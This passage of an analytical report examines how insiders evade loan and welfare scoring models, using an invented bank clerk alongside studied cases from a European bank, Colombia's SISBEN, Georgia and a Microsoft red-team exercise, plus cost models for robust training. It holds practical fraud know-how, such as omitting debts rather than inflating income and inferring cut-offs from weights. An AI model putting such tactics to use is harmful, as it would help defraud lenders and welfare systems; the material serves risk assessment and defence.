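The smallest fall with partial knowledge was slightly larger than the largest fall with none. But the range from 29 to 69 percent is wide, so the value of the same kind of knowledge depends heavily on which detector the plant runs. The plant attack also differs greatly from the loan office case, because the attacker manipulates timing over many steps, while the clerk fills in one form.

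### The claim that gray-box attacks succeed a third of the time

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, succeed at most 33 percent of the time in realistic settings, compared with 100 percent for white-box attacks. Their source is *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which Raff co-wrote.

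Richards and colleagues measured something narrower. They trained pairs of image classifiers of the same design, one as the surrogate and one as the target, and varied how many training pictures and how many classes the two shared. The attacker never queried the target. The study defined "success" as the target's accuracy on normal pictures minus its accuracy on altered ones. If a classifier is right about 70 percent of normal pictures, even a perfect attack scores only 70 on this measure, so the results cannot be compared with a white-box rate of 100 percent. The text reports no white-box result, but it highlights one transfer result of 35 percent, which is above the supposed maximum of 33 percent. The 33 percent may come from one of the paper's charts, but the paper does not support it as a general limit on gray-box attacks.

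Richards and colleagues found that sharing more training data with the target did not consistently help the attacker. On two of the four main datasets, attackers who shared more data did much better, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. On a third the correlation was 0.32, and on the last it was −0.43, meaning that attackers who shared more data tended to do worse. The researchers had no explanation. Results also varied more between runs when the attacker's model and the target had few classes in common, which is bad for an attacker who gets one attempt. A loan clerk doesn't have that problem, because "approve" and "refuse" are the only classes and she knows both.

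### Which fact helps the clerk most

The value of partial knowledge depends on what her screen shows. If it shows only "approve" or "refuse", knowing the cut-off is useless on its own, because she has no score to compare with it. The list of features lets her skip the seventeen fields that have no effect on the decision, but she would have started with income anyway. From a past refusal for "debt payments too high", she can learn which field to change but not by how much.

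Knowing the weights helps most. With them she can calculate the score of every case she remembers, and the cut-off must lie between the highest score the bank refused and the lowest it approved. If those are 0.797 and 0.802, she aims for 0.802. That takes one submission and, for the applicant on 3,000 euros, about 110 extra euros instead of the minimum 96. If she doesn't have the weights, she can estimate them by training a surrogate model on enough past cases.

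If the screen shows the score, a clerk can work out the weight on income from two entries, and then lacks only the cut-off. Cartella and colleagues' attacks on a loan model all failed without it. But a clerk who sees scores and decisions side by side will learn the cut-off within weeks, so a bank that displays scores gains little from keeping the rest of the model secret.

### What retraining changes

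Banks retrain their models as customers and the economy change, and each time the weights shift. Suppose the new version of the invented model is

z = −1.4 + 0.8I − 1.5D + 0.24Y

with the cut-off still at 0.80. The applicant with 3,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.50 and four years in the job now has a probability of 0.770 instead of 0.786. The old recipe of 96 extra euros brings it to 0.784, which is a refusal. She now needs 220 euros, and the clerk has no way to know that until she has collected new cases or used up more queries.

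Raff and colleagues recommend retraining for this reason, and describe quarterly retraining as a slow way to make attacks expire. They again cite Richards and colleagues, who varied the training data but did not test retraining over time. The Milan results are less encouraging. Surrogates built on older data, which ended more than a year before the detectors' training data began, did about as well as surrogates built on the detectors' own data. Google retrained its phishing filter daily, but the gray-box attack on it still succeeded every time because the attack needed only the rules and a visible score.

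Retraining mostly destroys precise knowledge. The weights and the exact size of the change needed go out of date, but the list of features usually stays valid for longer, and so does the knowledge that more income helps. If the clerk had added 300 euros, the application would have passed under the old model and would also pass under the new one, with a probability of 0.81. Retraining pushes her towards larger false figures, which are easier to spot against a payslip.

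## Recorded cases of staff adjusting the inputs to scoring systems

In the best-documented cases, bank or municipal staff changed the entries in scoring systems by hand, and economists worked this out from the records. The records contain no evidence that anyone used an algorithm to choose the changes.

The systems were also simpler than most of the models computer scientists attack. The bank used a statistical model fitted to the outcomes of past loans, while the welfare agencies used formulas in which officials had set the weight of each answer in advance. Both turn the answers into one number and compare it with a cut-off, so they are much alike for the person entering the data.

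A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so false entries show up as loans that fail more often than their ratings predict. A poverty score has no such later outcome, so researchers looking for proof of false entries have to search for odd patterns in the scores.

### A rating model that allowed retries

Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). Their earlier working paper, *Loan officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), describes the scoring system in detail and covers 242,011 applications to a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010.

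The bank gave each applicant five scores. The financial score came from income, living costs, assets and debts. The others came from personal details such as age, the customer's account activity, earlier loans at the bank, and the credit bureau Schufa. The model turned the five scores, s₁ to s₅, into a probability of default:

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(α + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅))

where α is a constant. The probability of repayment is one minus this, or 1/(1 + e^−(α + s₁ + … + s₅)). That is the invented bank's logistic regression, with five scores in place of three weighted fields. The bank calibrated the result to past defaults and sorted applicants into 24 classes, of which 1 was the best.

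The bank's system automatically refused any loan applicant whose rating was worse than the cut-off. An officer could turn down an applicant who had passed, but could not approve one who had failed. To get a refused application approved, the officer had to change the figures and submit it again. Officers had a reason to do this because their fee was proportional to the size of the loan. They did not know that the bank recorded every submission. Berg and colleagues call each submission a scoring trial, which is the same as a query.

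The working paper reproduces the trials for one loan of 4,000 euros on 4 May 2009, when an applicant needed a rating of 11 or better:

| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Automatic refusal |
| 16:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Automatic refusal |
| 16:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Refusal by the officer |
| 16:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Automatic refusal |
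| 16:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Acceptance |

Adding 50 euros to the customer's income was not enough for a pass, so the loan officer cut the customer's debts by 13,000 euros, which was. The officer then rejected that version, tried a cut of only 4,000 euros, and returned to 13,000 when the smaller cut failed. This looks very much like a search for the smallest false figure that would pass. The officer's attempts produced three different amounts for the same debts in under two minutes. This one loan does not show how common such searches were.

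### Retries moved with the cut-off

Officers who were only correcting typing errors would have little reason to resubmit applications near the cut-off more often than other applications. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, so applicants with ratings of 12 to 14 went from passing to failing. The table shows the average number of trials per application, by the applicant's rating on the first entry.

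| First rating | Before the change (cut-off 14) | After the change (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Officers submitted applicants with an initial rating of 12 about twice on average when that rating passed, and nearly three times after the cut-off was tightened and it no longer did. Applicants with an initial rating of 15 went from one class short of the cut-off to four, and officers submitted them fewer times, presumably because more of them looked hopeless. A change in the mix of customers could hardly explain why the extra submissions moved to the new cut-off. After Berg and colleagues controlled for differences between customers, loans and officers, a failing first rating was still associated with roughly 30 percent more submissions.

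These records also show how many resubmissions were normal at one bank. At least half of all applications took a single trial and the average was 1.83, though one application reached 69. Three trials would have looked ordinary for an applicant just short of the cut-off.

Of the roughly 35,400 applications that failed on the first entry, 15.8 percent, or about 5,600, passed on the last. Some of those changes were surely honest corrections.

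### Which entries the officers changed

The changes were concentrated in the financial score, which officers could influence most easily. It rose by an average of 0.188 for applications that had failed at first, against 0.029 for those that had passed, while the other four scores barely changed. Among those that had failed, the average ratio of assets to debts rose from 41 to 58 percent.

Officers retried less often for existing customers. Berg and colleagues explain that much of these customers' ratings came from account activity, which officers could not edit.

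Loans defaulted more often when officers had lowered the customer's recorded debts or living costs between the first and last trial, but not when they had raised assets or income. An officer had to support a higher income with documents, but could reduce debts by leaving some out.

The hypothetical clerk would probably be safer leaving out some of the applicant's debts than overstating the income, unless the bank gets its debt data from a credit bureau.

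### Defaults and the honest explanation

Applicants with the same final rating should be about equally likely to default, however many times an officer submitted their applications. Berg and colleagues compared defaults in the first twelve months between loans that had taken one or two trials and loans that had taken more.

Before the change, at the cut-off rating of 14, the default rate was 7.1 percent for loans with one or two trials and 12.1 percent for loans with more. After the change, at the new cut-off of 11, the rates were 7.8 and 10.1 percent. At nearly every other rating, the difference was small or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before 2009, for example, when a rating of 11 comfortably passed, the rates at 11 were 4.7 and 5.8 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

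So the model misjudged the very applicants whose figures officers had the most reason to alter.

Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default, and that the improvement between the first and last trial carried no useful information. If officers had only been correcting mistyped figures after checking the file, the corrected ratings would have been more accurate than the first ones. Loans also defaulted more often when the trials had followed each other quickly, which suggests that officers were not going back to the documents.

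Selective use of honest corrections is harder to rule out. An officer who rechecked only the refusals, and corrected only the mistakes that counted against the customer, could inflate ratings without entering a false figure. That might explain some of the extra defaults, but not a debt entered as 23,000, then 10,000, then 19,000, then 10,000 again.

The records also give evidence on whether officers prepared their inputs at home and submitted them once. If many had done this, first ratings would have piled up just inside the cut-off. A test found no jump in the number of first ratings there, but the estimate was imprecise, so a few careful officers could have gone undetected.

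Officers who had run more trials in the previous three months had higher default rates on their loans, even among loans with the same number of trials. Berg and colleagues think this is because experienced officers needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted. Busy officers may also have been less careful.

This is the closest real counterpart to the invented bank. The officers used a live statistical model through restricted accounts and changed its output by changing its inputs. This fits the definition of an evasion attack, although they worked by trial and error and didn't need to know the model's weights. The case is weaker evidence about more complex models, and it dates from 2008 to 2010, before most of the research on attacking tabular models.

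### What pay does

An ordinary bonus was enough to motivate officers at the European bank, whereas the hypothetical clerk acts for a friend or a fee. Berg and colleagues found in their published article that manipulation was widespread among officers, and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. A yearly sales target might produce that pattern, but a few corrupt individuals would not.

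*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a company that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay, in what the paper calls a controlled corporate experiment. Officers on the new scheme made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate was 28 percent higher. These figures show that volume pay loosens lending, but they do not separate false entries from poor judgement or from customers who borrowed too much.

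A more tightly controlled experiment comes from India. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid experienced loan officers to assess real applications from a large bank's files, and collected more than 14,000 lending decisions. No model was involved, and the officers gave the risk ratings themselves. Each pay scheme set three amounts:

- the payment for approving a loan that the customer repaid
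- the payment for approving a loan that defaulted
- the payment for declining

A volume scheme paid officers for approvals whether or not the customer repaid. Other schemes rewarded only loans that performed, and the strictest also penalised defaults. In half of the sessions, officers could read two of the nine sections of each file for free and had to pay 3 rupees for each further section, which let the researchers measure how much effort officers were willing to put into reviewing a file.

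Loan officers paid by volume made worse loans and rated them as safer, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' underlying quality. They inflated their ratings of the borrower's character and also of measures based on hard figures, such as how easily a business could cover its interest payments. The strictest pay scheme led officers to examine applications more closely and lend more profitably, while only slightly reducing the number of loans. Delaying payment by three months weakened both the benefits of the good schemes and the damage done by volume pay.

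The officers had no financial reason to inflate the ratings, which did not affect their pay. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers changed their beliefs to fit the decisions their pay encouraged, because they did not like to think they were approving bad loans. If that is right, some people who enter favourable inputs into a classifier do not see themselves as attacking it. A clerk on commission who has to choose between "employed" and "other" for a part-time contract may sincerely come to think that "employed" is the better description.

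The Indian experiment suggests that a bank moves the bias into the data if it replaces the officer's judgement with a model but keeps the volume bonus and the officer's control over the inputs. The European bank had done roughly that. The experiment cannot show how staff would treat a model that turns their entries into a score.

### Colombia, where officials received the formula

The loan officers had to find the tipping point by trying. In Colombia, local officials learned exactly how the score worked.

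In the 1990s the Colombian government began using a poverty score, SISBEN, to allocate welfare. Interviewers visited households, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, and the municipality processed the answers with a program supplied by the central government. The program calculated a weighted average of answers about utilities, housing, education, and household make-up and income. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest to 100. In towns and cities, people with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

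*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) reports a sharp jump in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump appeared when local officials received the scoring formula. A fuller draft, Camacho and Conover (2010), analyses about 18 million records of people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. It dates the formula's release to some time after July 1997, when the national planning department explained the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, the distribution of scores was smooth at the threshold of 47. From 1998, far more families scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

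Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched. Whoever lowered a score had therefore usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the result, as the hypothetical clerk does. An official who typed over the final score would have left a mismatch. A few municipalities did have mismatches, and some of these recorded scores of zero that the interview answers could not have produced.

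One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person handled all of these interviews. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same place and month. Of these, 97 percent had scores below 47, compared with about half of all people in a 1993 national survey. Interviewers had recorded 91 percent of the flagged people after 1997.

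Several innocent explanations do not account for the cliff in the scores at 47. The formula can produce about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the scores they give do not bunch below 47. Separate household surveys from 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, show no jump, so Colombia's 1999 recession does not explain the cliff. Nor does a later move to interviewing poorer neighbourhoods, because the mix of neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant and a poorer sample would shift the whole distribution to the left without creating a cliff at one number.

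The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, but only in the six months before the vote. This pattern suggests that local politicians were involved. The jump was somewhat smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, which suggests that scrutiny helped a little. The evidence on scrutiny is weaker than the evidence from the scores because the municipalities compared differ in many other ways.

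Camacho and Conover estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that about three million people had their scores altered between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number of people who should have qualified according to survey data.

The timing alone doesn't show how much of this came from knowing the formula, because officials got the formula at about the time voters learned that they needed a low score. Before that, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and politicians held more interviews before elections to please them.

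Municipalities had also been using the scoring program before 1997, so an official could in principle have found, by trial and error, answers that produced a low score. The formula probably made this much easier, especially for someone who wanted thousands of low scores at once. The case is good evidence that full knowledge of a score, together with control over its inputs, leads to manipulation when there is something to gain, but it does not isolate the effect of the knowledge alone.

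### The Colombian redesign

The government responded with a second version of SISBEN, which started in 2003 and had a new questionnaire and a new, secret formula. It also limited interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that documents continued manipulation by individuals under the new system. A person can give false answers without knowing the formula, for example by leaving out a television set.

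The fourth version, which the planning department designed in 2016, relied on checking the answers. *Experimenting with poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, describes a plan to compare people's answers with at least 34 public and private databases, including pension, tax, health, education and property records and data from a credit bureau. The questionnaire also asks more about income, and the formula now includes an estimate of how much a person could earn.

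Decree 441 of 2017 set out what happens when the records disagree. The planning department removes a record outright in cases of death, a court order or duplication. For other inconsistencies, it marks the record "under verification" and tells the municipality, which must decide whether to exclude the person or hold a new interview. Grounds for this include an income above a set level, an unreported change of circumstances, and an unjustified change to the information in the file. The last ground would cover a second entry made by a clerk as well as one made by a household.

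In an early check against health and pension data, the department marked 653,000 cases for verification because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. It presented the result as a success against cheats, but the count does not measure how much manipulation there had been or how much the checks prevented. A register may still list a dead person just because nobody updated the record, and people's incomes change.

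The planning department still keeps the formula confidential. It refused Fundación Karisma's request for details, saying that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information. Lopez objects that citizens cannot challenge a score they do not understand, and that errors in the databases can deprive poor people of essential services. The objection is strong and also applies to banks, where giving reasons for a refusal helps dishonest clerks as well as honest applicants. Checks against outside records avoid this conflict between transparency and fraud prevention because they still work when everyone knows the formula, but they cannot verify answers that no database contains.

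### Georgia, where the applicants did it

A jump at a threshold shows that someone adjusted the inputs, but not who. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) reports the same kind of pattern in a case where the applicants were responsible.

The country of Georgia pays cash benefits to poor households according to a score from a formula that the government approved at the end of 2014. Benefits fall in steps as the score rises, and the largest step is at 65,000. The agency interviews each household to calculate its score. A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new interview after a year.

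Scores from the first interviews were distributed smoothly across the 65,000 threshold, but scores from the final interviews bunched just below it. The agency had recorded the reason for every repeat interview, so the researchers could separate those requested by households from those the agency started itself. About 10 percent of households just below the threshold had asked for a new interview, compared with about 30 percent just above it. Repeat interviews started by the agency showed no such jump.

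Households that asked for another interview were then much less likely to report owning livestock. Their reports of land and buildings, which are hard to move or hide, did not change. The European loan officers also preferred to change unverifiable entries when they shortened lists of debts.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for a new interview as an attempt at manipulation. This is a strong assumption, because households just above the threshold also have the most to gain from correcting real mistakes. The fall in reported livestock could mean that households hid animals, or that they sold them before the interview and reported truthfully.

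The Georgian case suggests that a bank may not be able to tell from a suspicious file whether an applicant lied to an honest clerk or the clerk lied for the applicant. Either can produce the same form and the same cluster of approvals just past the cut-off. In Georgia, the record of who had asked for the second interview settled the question. A bank would need equivalent records, such as the original documents, the figures the customer first gave, and a note of who changed them.

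### The nearest machine-learning case

None of these people calculated a perturbation. The closest public record of an attack combining insider access with computed inputs is a company's exercise against its own systems.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an operation by a Microsoft red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses. The team disrupted an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It used a valid account to get into the network, where it found the model file and the training data. It used these to prepare altered inputs offline, then submitted them to the live service through an exposed interface.

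The exercise shows that a complete evasion attack on a working service inside a large company can start with a valid login. It also shows that an insider's position can turn a gray-box attacker into a white-box one. Once the team had the model itself, it did not have to build a surrogate.

The red team exercise is weaker evidence about the loan clerk, because the team were specialists who had permission and did not risk their jobs. Their account also let them reach the model file, which a restricted account does not. The first failure was therefore one of access. If the company had locked away the file and the data, the team would have had to work from the outside, as the loan clerk does.

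## How much damage one account can do

A clerk with a restricted account can't reach the model file, but she can still cost the bank money one application at a time. The loss is the product of four numbers:

loss = n × s × c × d

Here n is the number of applications she alters each working day, s is the share of those that the classifier then approves, c is the bank's average cost for each wrong approval, and d is the number of working days until someone finds out. Suppose she alters one application a day, 60 percent get through, each costs the bank 1,500 euros, and discovery takes 250 working days, or about a year. The loss is then

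1 × 0.6 × 1,500 × 250 = 225,000 euros

All four inputs are invented for illustration. The formula also treats them as independent, but a clerk who altered five applications a day would probably be caught much sooner. If the bank noticed after one month, or 21 working days, she would have cost it 94,500 euros, less than half as much as the patient clerk.

### What limits each factor

The clerk enters about thirty applications a day and has no reason to cheat on most of them. At the European bank whose loan officers retried refused applications, about 15 percent of applications failed on the first entry. At that rate, the model would refuse four or five of the clerk's thirty, so if she altered one a day, she would be helping roughly a quarter of the people it refuses. If she altered only one a month, for friends, the yearly loss would be 10,800 euros.

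The share of attempts that succeed depends on other checks as well as the classifier. In a simulation by Carminati and colleagues, a thief got between 59 and 100 percent of transfers past three fraud detectors, but the clerk's forms also have to pass a payslip check or get a colleague's signature.

The cost of a wrong approval is harder to see. The bank doesn't lose the whole loan every time, because many of these borrowers repay. Suppose it earns 1,250 euros on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on one that defaults. It then breaks even on an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.80, which is where the invented bank set its cut-off. For an applicant with a lower probability r, the expected cost is

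6,250 × (0.80 − r)

The applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month has a probability of 0.786, so approving her costs the bank about 90 euros on average. An applicant whose approval costs 1,500 euros would have a probability of 0.56, and the clerk would have to add about 1,270 euros to that person's monthly income to get an approval. So as long as the model's scores are right, subtle changes cause only small losses per error. At 90 euros per error instead of 1,500, the yearly loss in the example falls from 225,000 euros to 13,500.

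However, the model's scores may be wrong for these applicants. Berg and colleagues found that default rates at the cut-off were up to five percentage points higher among repeatedly resubmitted loans. At the invented bank, a five-point increase would add about 310 euros to the cost of each loan.

Raff and colleagues use a loan to explain why an error caused by an attacker can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. An ordinary borrower may pay the money back voluntarily or under legal pressure, while an attacker may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If the clerk takes a fee from someone who never intends to repay, the bank loses the whole loan, however close the form was to the cut-off.

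### How long it takes to find out

The best current figures on how long insider fraud lasts before detection come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 frauds that employees, managers and owners committed against their own organisations. Examiners investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months, close to the 250 working days in the example. The median was 8 months both for staff below management level and in banking and financial services. If the clerk's fraud lasted 8 months, the total would be about 150,000 euros.

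*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), an older Carnegie Mellon University study of insider fraud in US finance, found much longer delays. It covered 80 fraud cases from 2005 to 2012, according to Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services sector*. On average, the insiders had been in the job for more than five years before they began the fraud, as the Software Engineering Institute's *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* (2012) reports. Dark Reading's *Insider Financial Fraud Largely Unsophisticated, But Costly* (2012) puts the time until detection at nearly 32 months. If the clerk went undetected that long, the bank would lose about 600,000 euros.

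Part of the gap is probably statistical, because a few very long frauds raise an average but hardly affect a median. Employers also seem to have become faster at detecting fraud. The median duration in ACFE's reports fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in 2022, and has stayed there. Both studies cover only discovered frauds, so true durations are likely longer.

In ACFE's cases, the median time to detect a fraud was 8 months at organisations that ran surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't. It was 9 months at organisations that monitored their data proactively and 16 months at those that didn't. Organisations with these controls differ from the rest in other ways, including size, so the controls may not explain the whole gap.

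A false loan application may take longer to discover than theft. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme behind the 2012 study, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that insiders usually commit fraud through online actions they perform every day. Their employers often learn of it from an audit or from outsiders such as customers, but a customer who has received a loan she shouldn't have has no reason to complain.

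Defaults are more likely to expose the clerk. Suppose that in a normal year 4,500 of her applications become loans and 5 percent (225) default. Chance alone would move that number by about 15 in either direction. Her 150 altered loans would add about 66 defaults if the borrowers had a repayment probability of 0.56, but only about 32 if they were all just below the cut-off. The bank could notice either increase by comparing clerks, but not quickly, because borrowers may take a year or more to default.

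### Fraud and breach statistics

The example's loss of 225,000 euros is high for a single clerk. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000 overall, but $50,000 for staff below management level and $64,000 for such staff in banking and financial services. Median losses from staff frauds grew by about $6,300 a month, about a third of the 18,750 euros a month that the invented clerk costs her bank. The average loss in banking was $1,535,000, so a small number of very large cases dominate the total.

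The comparison is imperfect because most of these frauds were thefts, in which the fraudster keeps what the employer loses. The clerk might receive 200 euros for an approval that costs the bank 1,500. She would earn 30,000 euros in a year for causing 225,000 euros of damage, which is a poor return for risking her job. This suggests that fewer people would try it than the size of the loss would lead one to expect, unless the employer pays them per loan, as the European bank did.

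Breach statistics give a rough idea of how often insiders misuse their access. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), covers more than 22,000 breaches. Insiders appear in 12 percent of them, but that includes honest mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse accounts for 766 breaches, or about 3.4 percent, down from a peak of nearly 8 percent in the 2024 edition. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in which organisations contribute data. The motive was convenience in 60 percent of the misuse breaches, for example when employees emailed company files to themselves so they could work from home, and money in 33 percent.

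These numbers are weak evidence about evasion attacks because Verizon counts data breaches, which involve disclosing information. A clerk who types 3,096 instead of 3,000 discloses nothing, so her fraud would not appear in the count even if the bank caught her and reported it.

### What breaks the limits

The formula assumes one person working through one account. If five clerks at a branch share a login, they can submit five times as many altered applications through it, and the access log can't show which clerk submitted each one. Discovery also takes longer because the bank has to work out who was using the account, and the threat of dismissal becomes a much weaker deterrent.

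The cost per wrong decision rises if an approval automatically triggers other decisions. A bank might offer every approved borrower an overdraft and a credit card without reviewing the file again. If these add 1,000 euros to the average cost per wrong decision, the example's loss rises from 225,000 to 375,000 euros with no extra work by the clerk. The approved loan may also raise the borrower's score on later applications, since the European bank's model gave points for a customer's earlier loans and account activity.

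Raff and colleagues describe a government tax office in China that used face recognition to validate invoices. Attackers stole photos of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live face, and obtained $77 million. Nothing in the description suggests that the attackers were employees, but the case shows how large the loss can get when a classifier's answer leads to payment without human review.

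A method can also spread to colleagues. A clerk can explain "leave out the second car loan" in a few seconds, and the bank may catch one clerk without learning about the others. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two, and $324,000 with three or more, although the median duration was 12 months in all three groups. Two people stole slightly more than twice as much as one. Groups of three or more stole even more per person, unless the groups were large. This may be because colleagues who should have checked each other were both involved, or because large frauds need more people.

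If the bank retrains the classifier on its own past cases, the altered applications become training data. Each one pairs an inflated income with the repayment record of a poorer borrower, so the new model gives income slightly too little weight. Honest applicants with good incomes then score slightly worse. But one clerk would hardly change the model. If 200 clerks each enter 7,500 applications a year, her 150 false approvals are 0.01 percent of the total.

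Widespread manipulation would do more harm. The first ratings at the European bank were the informative ones, so a bank that keeps only the final version of each application discards its better data.

### Choosing the most promising cases

An attacker can succeed more often, without altering more cases, by choosing carefully which ones to alter. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps a thief who has taken over customers' accounts on an online shopping platform. Their data covered more than three million real transactions by over 500,000 users. Their simulated thief trained a surrogate fraud detector on some of the users' activity, inserted fake purchases into each user's history, and recorded how much fake spending went undetected. A second model then learned to predict, from a user's past purchases, how easy that user would be to rob.

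In a simulation by Doytshman and colleagues, the thief made 54 percent more profit by robbing only the users with high scores. The benefit depended heavily on how well the thief already evaded detection. Choosing victims increased the money stolen by 166 percent when purchases were inserted at random, but by only 30 percent when they were computed to fool the detector, because those purchases already went undetected 92 to 98 percent of the time. The study did not observe real fraudsters or employees.

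The result only partly applies to the loan clerk. A thief who finds an easy victim keeps the money, so a higher success rate means a larger loss. The clerk's easiest cases, however, are the applicants just below the cut-off, who cost the bank about 90 euros each. Choosing them raises s and lowers c, and the bank may lose less than it would to a careless clerk who helped anyone who asked. Selection becomes dangerous when the clerk has information missing from the model's inputs, for example that an applicant with a good-looking file is about to leave the country.

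### When a robust model pays for itself

The bank could reduce the clerk's success rate by training the classifier to resist small changes. Doing this usually makes the classifier less accurate on honest applications, so the question is how much accuracy the bank should give up. Raff and colleagues built a simple cost model for this, using the following quantities:

- A, the accuracy of the ordinary model
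- p, the share of all decisions that are attacks
- z, the accuracy lost by making the model robust
- cₙ, the cost of an ordinary error
- cₐ, the cost of an error caused by an attacker

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model misjudges an attacked input only as often as any other input. The two models cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

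The left side is the ordinary model's cost, first from honest cases and then from attacks. The right side is the same for the robust model. Subtracting the terms that appear on both sides leaves cₐpA = z × (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp), and so

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

The robust model is worth using only if it loses less accuracy than this. (The simplified equation printed in the paper doesn't follow from the first one, apparently because a z has dropped out after cₙ. With the z restored, it gives the same result.)

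Suppose the ordinary model is right 95 percent of the time and 1 percent of decisions are attacks. If both kinds of error cost the same, the bank can give up z = 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. If an attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary error, the bank could give up 32 points. At that same cost ratio, if only 0.01 percent of decisions are attacks, the figure drops to about 0.5 points. The result depends almost entirely on how common attacks are and how much they cost relative to ordinary errors, and a bank is unlikely to know either well.

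The assumption that every attack succeeds is also too pessimistic. If only a share s of them fool the ordinary model, the break-even becomes

z = cₐp(s − (1 − A)) / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

The table gives z in percentage points for a model that is 95 percent accurate. The last column uses the one-third success rate that Raff and colleagues quote for gray-box attacks. As explained earlier, their source doesn't support that rate as a general limit.

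| Attacks as a share of decisions | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | All succeed | 60% succeed | A third succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 50 | 31.9 | 18.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

A lower attack success rate weakens the case for a robust model, but much less than if attacks were rarer or less damaging.

The invented bank is close to the bottom row. Its 200 clerks each enter thirty applications a day, and one clerk alters one application a day, so one in 6,000, or 0.017 percent, is altered. Even if each attack cost 50 times as much as an ordinary error and 60 percent succeeded, the bank should give up no more than about 0.45 points of accuracy. At equal costs, the limit is about 0.01 points. The limits are low because there are so many honest applications. The clerks enter 1.5 million applications a year, so losing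 one point of accuracy would mean 15,000 more wrong decisions a year, compared with the 150 the dishonest clerk causes.

At the European bank, by contrast, about 2.3 percent of applications failed on the first entry and passed on the last. If all of those were manipulation and cost the same as ordinary errors, a robust model that stopped them would have been worth roughly two points of accuracy. The cost model assumes that robustness stops every attack, but a robust model resists only small changes, and a loan officer can always make a larger one, such as removing 13,000 euros of debt from a form. Robustness still helps if it forces officers to tell lies large enough for a payslip to expose.

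### What robust models cost

Raff and colleagues rate z "medium" for evasion by gray-box attackers but give no number. They explain that ordinary models get some of their accuracy from weak correlations that an attacker can exploit. A robust model ignores many of these correlations. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, they still describe robust models as usually less accurate, but add that general methods have improved every year and now work reasonably well for images.

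They also count the cost of training, which they put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model. If D is the extra cost per decision and both kinds of error cost the same amount c, the break-even is

c = D / (Ap − z)

For example, if a robust model costs an extra 90,000 euros over 100,000 decisions, it adds 0.90 euros per decision. With 95 percent accuracy, attacks on 1 percent of decisions and a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy, the robust model saves money only if a wrong decision costs more than 200 euros. If the lost accuracy z is larger than Ap, the accuracy multiplied by the share of decisions attacked, the robust model never saves money, however much an error costs.

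A thousandfold increase in training compute can be enough to make robust training impractical for a large image model. A logistic regression on twenty fields trains in a few seconds, so a thousand times longer is perhaps an hour. The main drawback for a bank would be lost accuracy, which it can measure by training a standard and a robust version on the same loans and comparing them on unaltered applications.

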